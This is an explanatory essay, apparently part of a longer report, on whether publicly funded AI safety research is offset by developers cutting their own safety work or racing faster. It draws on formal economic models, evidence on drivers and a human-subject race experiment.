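Governments have other ways to deal with the costs that grants don't cover. Rules that bind all developers can reduce how much each loses by delaying. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety makes companies invest more in it, but a strict minimum lowers their profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A government could also buy only AI systems that have certain safeguards, at a price that covers the cost of running them. Paying for each use of a safeguard, through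 a subsidy to developers or a tax benefit for customers, would cover use cost most directly. But someone would have to check that the safeguard was switched on and worked, and the public would have to keep paying for as long as people used the product.

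## How developers respond when safety becomes cheaper

When research makes a safeguard cheaper, a developer's AI becomes safer if the developer changes nothing else. But the developer might instead cut its own safety work or release a more dangerous system than it would have before. Either response can cancel some of the benefit that the grant paid for.

### Crowding out and risk compensation

The crowding out of a developer's own safety work is easy to confuse with risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

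Suppose a developer spends $10m a year on testing its models, and a grant provides free tests that would have cost it $4m. If the developer cuts its own spending to $6m, its models get as much testing as before and the grant only saves the company money, which is called crowding out. If it keeps spending $10m, it will find and fix more faults. But it may then feel safe enough to let a model handle customers' bank accounts without supervision, which is called risk compensation.

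Crowding out stops once a company has no safety budget left to cut. Risk compensation has no such limit, and the extra danger can be greater than the danger that the research removed. A funder could discourage crowding out by helping only companies that keep up their own safety spending, but this wouldn't stop those companies from releasing more dangerous products.

In Tsoy's model, client firms collect less safety data when their provider collects more, which is called crowding out. It also leaves a company with money to spend on other things, including speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between getting to AGI first and making it safe. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on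 safety, but above a certain number of firms it makes a catastrophe more likely. A free discovery that saves each developer $60m could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few developers and increase it when there are many.

### One developer and no competitors

Risk compensation can occur without competition. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell shows this in a model with a single developer. He assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so there is none to crowd out.

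Outsiders first supply an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or works as intended. The developer picks the C that maximises

(C + k) × P, where P = e^(−C/S)

P is the chance of survival. The number k is how much the developer values life without AI, on a scale where the catastrophe is zero. Trammell measures C in units that each add the same amount to the developer's satisfaction if there is no catastrophe.

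One more unit of C raises the first factor by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

C = S − k

as long as S is greater than k. If S is smaller, the developer builds nothing.

Let k be 1. With two units of safety work, the developer chooses a C of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. Outsiders then double their safety work to four units. Survival would rise to 78% if the developer kept C at 1. But the developer now prefers a C of 3, so survival falls to 47%, which is lower than before the extra safety work.

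This happens because doubling S makes the developer double C + k. Since k, the value of life without AI, stays the same, C has to triple from 1 to 3. If k were zero, C would exactly double and survival would stay at 37% however much safety work outsiders did. In this model, safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

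Safety work backfires with the developer that has something to lose because that developer was the one holding back. With one unit of safety work or less, it builds nothing and everyone survives. Trammell compares this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes.

The developer is acting reasonably by its own standards. The value it expects, (C + k) × P, rises from 1.2 to 1.9 when safety work doubles, because the extra capability outweighs the extra risk. If everyone had the same values and shared equally in the benefits, they would all accept that risk. But other people would die in the catastrophe too, and they may benefit much less from the AI if it works.

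A developer that overestimates its safety does far worse. Suppose it believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. If they have done two units, it chooses a C of 3 instead of 1, and survival drops from 61% to 22%. If they have done four, survival is 17%. Research could encourage this mistake if it removed noticeable faults, such as rude answers, but left rarer and more dangerous ones.

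The result does not depend heavily on the exact formula for survival. In a reply to a reader, Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S with k at zero, and the probability of survival again stays constant, at two thirds, whatever outsiders do. In both versions, safety work reduces the danger of each extra unit of capability, so the developer chooses more capability. Similarly, a government that pays for better carrot farming should expect people to eat more carrots, because the price falls.

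### A limit on capability changes the answer

In the model so far, the developer could always gain by making C larger. In reality, the possible gain at any one time is limited, even from a perfectly safe system, partly because more capable systems cost more to build and run. The table compares Trammell's model with no limit on C to the same model with C limited to at most 3, using k = 1 in both cases.

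| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

Up to four units of safety work, the limit makes no difference. Beyond that, the developer would like to build a more capable system but can't, so all additional safety work goes into making the same system less dangerous. It takes six units to get back to the survival rate at two. A small grant programme that raised safety work from two units to four would do harm, while one large enough to raise it to 12 would help. Trammell thinks the real turning point would be less sharp, because developers can almost always make some use of a little more capability.

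Flying has passed this point. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight. Airlines had little reason to offset these gains by flying recklessly, since that would have saved passengers at most a few minutes and a little money on their tickets.

Whether AI has passed this point depends on how much developers hold back because of danger. A reader of Trammell's post objected that they hardly do, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell mostly agreed about the present, but thought there was a good chance this would change. It has changed a little, with Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay to pretraining, but these are too short for better safety research to undo much. If companies adopted voluntary waits of several months, a safety breakthrough could become a reason to end them early. A waiting period fixed by law would not shrink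 in this way.

The kind of safety work also matters. Trammell recommends work that makes the system a developer already planned to release much safer, but does less for the more powerful system it was holding back. Better monitoring of today's customer-service agents might qualify. A method that made much stronger agents safe enough to sell would be more likely to bring them to market. That method might still be worth having, because if the developer would release those agents regardless, they are the ones that most need to be safe.

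### What rivals do with a breakthrough

A working paper by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe (2022) adds competition. According to Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into a web app, a curve shows the greatest safety each company can achieve at each level of performance. Better performance makes a company more likely to beat its rivals but also more likely to cause a disaster.

A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance less risky, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer than before. But every company knows that its rivals can use the breakthrough to pursue higher performance. If they all speed up, the safety gain can disappear completely.

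Rivals cannot respond like this if they are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where going any faster would be prohibitively expensive. The breakthrough then goes entirely into safety. The limit on C in Trammell's model has the same effect. Safety research therefore reliably makes companies that care little about safety safer, because they are already going as fast as they can. Somewhat careful companies still have room to speed up, so small improvements may not make them any safer until research has made safety cheap enough to bring them to the boundary.

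The model can also produce a net increase in risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The increase requires a safety improvement that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race. Trammell's formula for survival makes a similar assumption about the improvement, which is one reason safety work backfires so easily in that model. Real safeguards often stop working on more capable AI systems. This is usually a drawback, but it also means that a developer can't use them to justify building a much more powerful system.

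The web app includes two other cases in which safety research reduces risk. In one, only the leading company gets the improvement. In the other, a company that is behind gets it while the leader is already at its boundary. Published results fit neither case because everyone gets them at once.

Governments face similar choices with military technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rival states that can deploy a new technology at full power, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait until they understand it better. A disaster would harm both. In one example, the states are only mildly hostile and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the full-power version has more than about a 20% chance, the states can avoid using it until one of them has mastered the technology. If it has less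 than about a 17% chance, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the full-power version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the total risk, though a large enough cut would reduce it.

Although bitter enemies face more risk to begin with, a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the total risk between them than between states that get on fairly well. Enemies are already willing to use the full version when it is quite dangerous, so they have less caution to give up when it becomes safer.

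### Both responses in one model

Jensen and colleagues let competing developers choose how much computing to spend on safety and how much on performance, so their equations allow for both crowding out and risk compensation. A developer's safety is

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where X is the computing it spends on safety and p is its system's performance. The number s gives the odds against its causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't cause one. α measures how much extra computing improves safety, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance itself is p = B · Y^β, where Y is the computing spent on performance and β measures how much it helps.

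A is how much safety a developer gets for a given effort. It is the most important number for research funders, because a published safety method would raise it for everyone. But the paper's four main claims are about the price of computing, not about raising A. They cover what happens when the price changes for everyone, when one developer gets a very large discount, when the more productive developer gets a discount, and when the more safety-conscious developer gets one. A varies only in the last case, and only because the developers disagree about its value.

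The paper's best-known condition, θ > α/β, is also about the price of computing, so a funder cannot use it to predict whether cheaper safety methods will backfire. When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if this condition holds. Suppose cheaper computing leads developers to use four times as much of it for both safety and performance, and α and β are both 0.5. Their odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 41%. If θ is 1.5, they get 29% worse, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

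The equations can still show what a rise in A would do. Suppose two identical developers have α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, and each would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning the race. At first each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the total risk is 19%. Then a published method doubles A.

| Situation | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Before the new method | 19.0% |
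| After it, if the developers change nothing | 10.2% |
| After they also cut computing for safety by 23% | 11.6% |
| After they also raise computing for performance by 51% | 13.9% |

The cut in safety computing is an example of crowding out, and the rise in performance computing is an example of risk compensation. Together they cancel about two fifths of the benefit, and risk compensation accounts for more of that loss. The method is still clearly worth having. The two fifths is only an example, because other values would give different results. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them in general.

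*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that developers offset part of the benefit of more productive safety research. In its model, three laboratories race to build AI that outperforms the best human experts. Each starts by using half of its computing to make AI more capable and 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing for capability research from 50% to 61%, which cancels some of that reduction.

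Forcing the laboratories to use more computing for safety has a similar result. If each must use 25% of its computing for safety, they put the other 75% into capability research and the risk is 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to about 4%. Gan uses this to criticise the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. The model probably exaggerates how readily companies would speed up, because its laboratories lose nothing by giving their customers no computing at all.

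### Safety progress can also make it easier to slow down

Developers have little reason to wait if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. In Gan's main example, if safety knowledge stopped growing, even developers that could agree on a common speed would not slow down, because doing so would only prolong their exposure to the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, at a speed g. The firms can develop AI at any speed up to 1. If either goes above the safe level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the simplest version, its rate is a constant λ. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. (These letters have nothing to do with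 Jensen's.)

The firms will not keep to the safe level permanently if

λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing whatever happens stops being a stable outcome if

λ > (1 − g)α

Between the two, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3. The firms hold back only if they would gain less than λ by racing. If safety research advances at half their top speed, the first formula gives a gain of 0.5, so they race. If it advances at nine tenths of their top speed, the second formula gives a gain of 0.2, and the firms can keep to the safe level because doing so hardly slows them down. But if research also made it less dangerous to go above the safe level, cutting λ to 0.05, they would race again because the gain of 0.2 would exceed λ.

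Two kinds of safety research can have opposite effects on the race between AI developers. Better alignment methods might raise the level of capability that is safe, while better emergency plans might tempt developers to exceed that level by making it less deadly to do so. Emergency plans may still save lives on balance, but a funder can't assume that companies will be as careful as before.

This model gives funders a reason for hope that Trammell's leaves out, because faster safety research can reduce what firms give up by being cautious. The model also depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. If a company can keep a new AI model secret for long enough, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and the agreement to go slowly may break down.

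### Evidence from drivers

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and economists sometimes call risk compensation the Peltzman effect. But as Trammell acknowledges, many later studies, including some that followed up Peltzman's work, found little or no compensation.

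Trammell gives two reasons not to dismiss the idea. One is a well-known thought experiment in which the law bans seat belts and every steering wheel has a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. People would surely drive more carefully. The other is that drivers may take years to notice that cars have become safer and change their habits, so a study of only the first few years would miss the effect. The thought experiment is a convincing argument that people respond to danger, but it gives little indication of how much they respond to an ordinary improvement. Because of the possible delay, short studies could miss a large effect, but there may also be no effect to find.

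The evidence is apparently stronger for NASCAR, the American car racing series. Trammell's explanation is that a racing driver can win by going slightly faster, while an ordinary driver saves only a few minutes. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a similar finding from youth ice hockey, where compulsory helmets were associated with more aggressive play.

AI developers resemble racing drivers more than commuters because a small lead can be worth a lot to them. But racing drivers risk their own lives, while much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company, so drivers are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI.

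### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race where speed is risky. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90% if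 the winner had chosen unsafe development in every round, and proportionally lower if they had chosen it in fewer rounds.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices | Winner's risk at the average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% |

Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. The researchers also found no link between liking gambling in general and choosing unsafe development more often, though they had expected one.

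Players took more risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, which looks like risk compensation, but this cancelled less than 2% of the safety gain. At a maximum of 90%, a winner with the average share of unsafe choices had a 51% chance of a setback. Lowering the maximum to 10% would have cut this to 5.6% if players had behaved the same way, and the actual figure was 6.4%.

Even this small effect is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other differences. Players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would harm others.

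Players' choices were more closely tied to their rivals' behavior than to risk. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. The pattern was strong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, players who were further ahead chose unsafe development less often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version that didn't separate players by their previous choices, those who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

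If AI companies behave like these players, they will pay more attention to each other than to the level of danger. Free safety research would then cause little risk compensation, because it reaches every company and puts none of them behind. It would also do little to stop them from copying a rival that cuts corners.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A related objection is that some safety research speeds up AI development directly, even if nobody takes more risks because of it. Critics often cite RLHF, which made chatbots more useful as well as better aligned. More useful products bring in money, which companies can spend on building more powerful models.

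The disagreement is partly about whether capability means what a system is able to do or what people can get done with it. Alignment research improves what people can get done almost by definition, since a system that ignores its user's wishes isn't much use. It may also improve what the system is able to do. For instance, a system that learns people's values from examples may need a very good understanding of human psychology.

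Trammell keeps this objection separate from risk compensation, though RLHF may be an example of both. The method may have helped companies build more advanced systems and made them comfortable releasing systems they would otherwise have kept back.

One reply is that companies would have developed RLHF anyway because it was so profitable. If so, the people who worked on it for safety reasons brought it forward by only a short time. But the safety benefits would then have come anyway, which weakens the case for funding such research. This is a reason to fund work that companies have little commercial reason to do and that is less likely to speed them up.

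Another reply is that safety research may be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI, provided it reduces the danger enough. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much. In the model, each month of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 8%. If a new method makes AI safer but brings every later level forward by a month, the world has one month less to prepare for each, so the method has to reduce the danger by more than about 8% to be worthwhile. If it brings them forward by six months, it has to reduce the danger by more than about 40%.

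The 8% comes from Gan's assumptions, not measurement, but the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about how fast safety research is progressing. The faster someone thinks it is progressing, the more they should worry about losing six months of it. Someone who thinks progress is slow loses less by going faster, but has to explain why the new method would be an exception.
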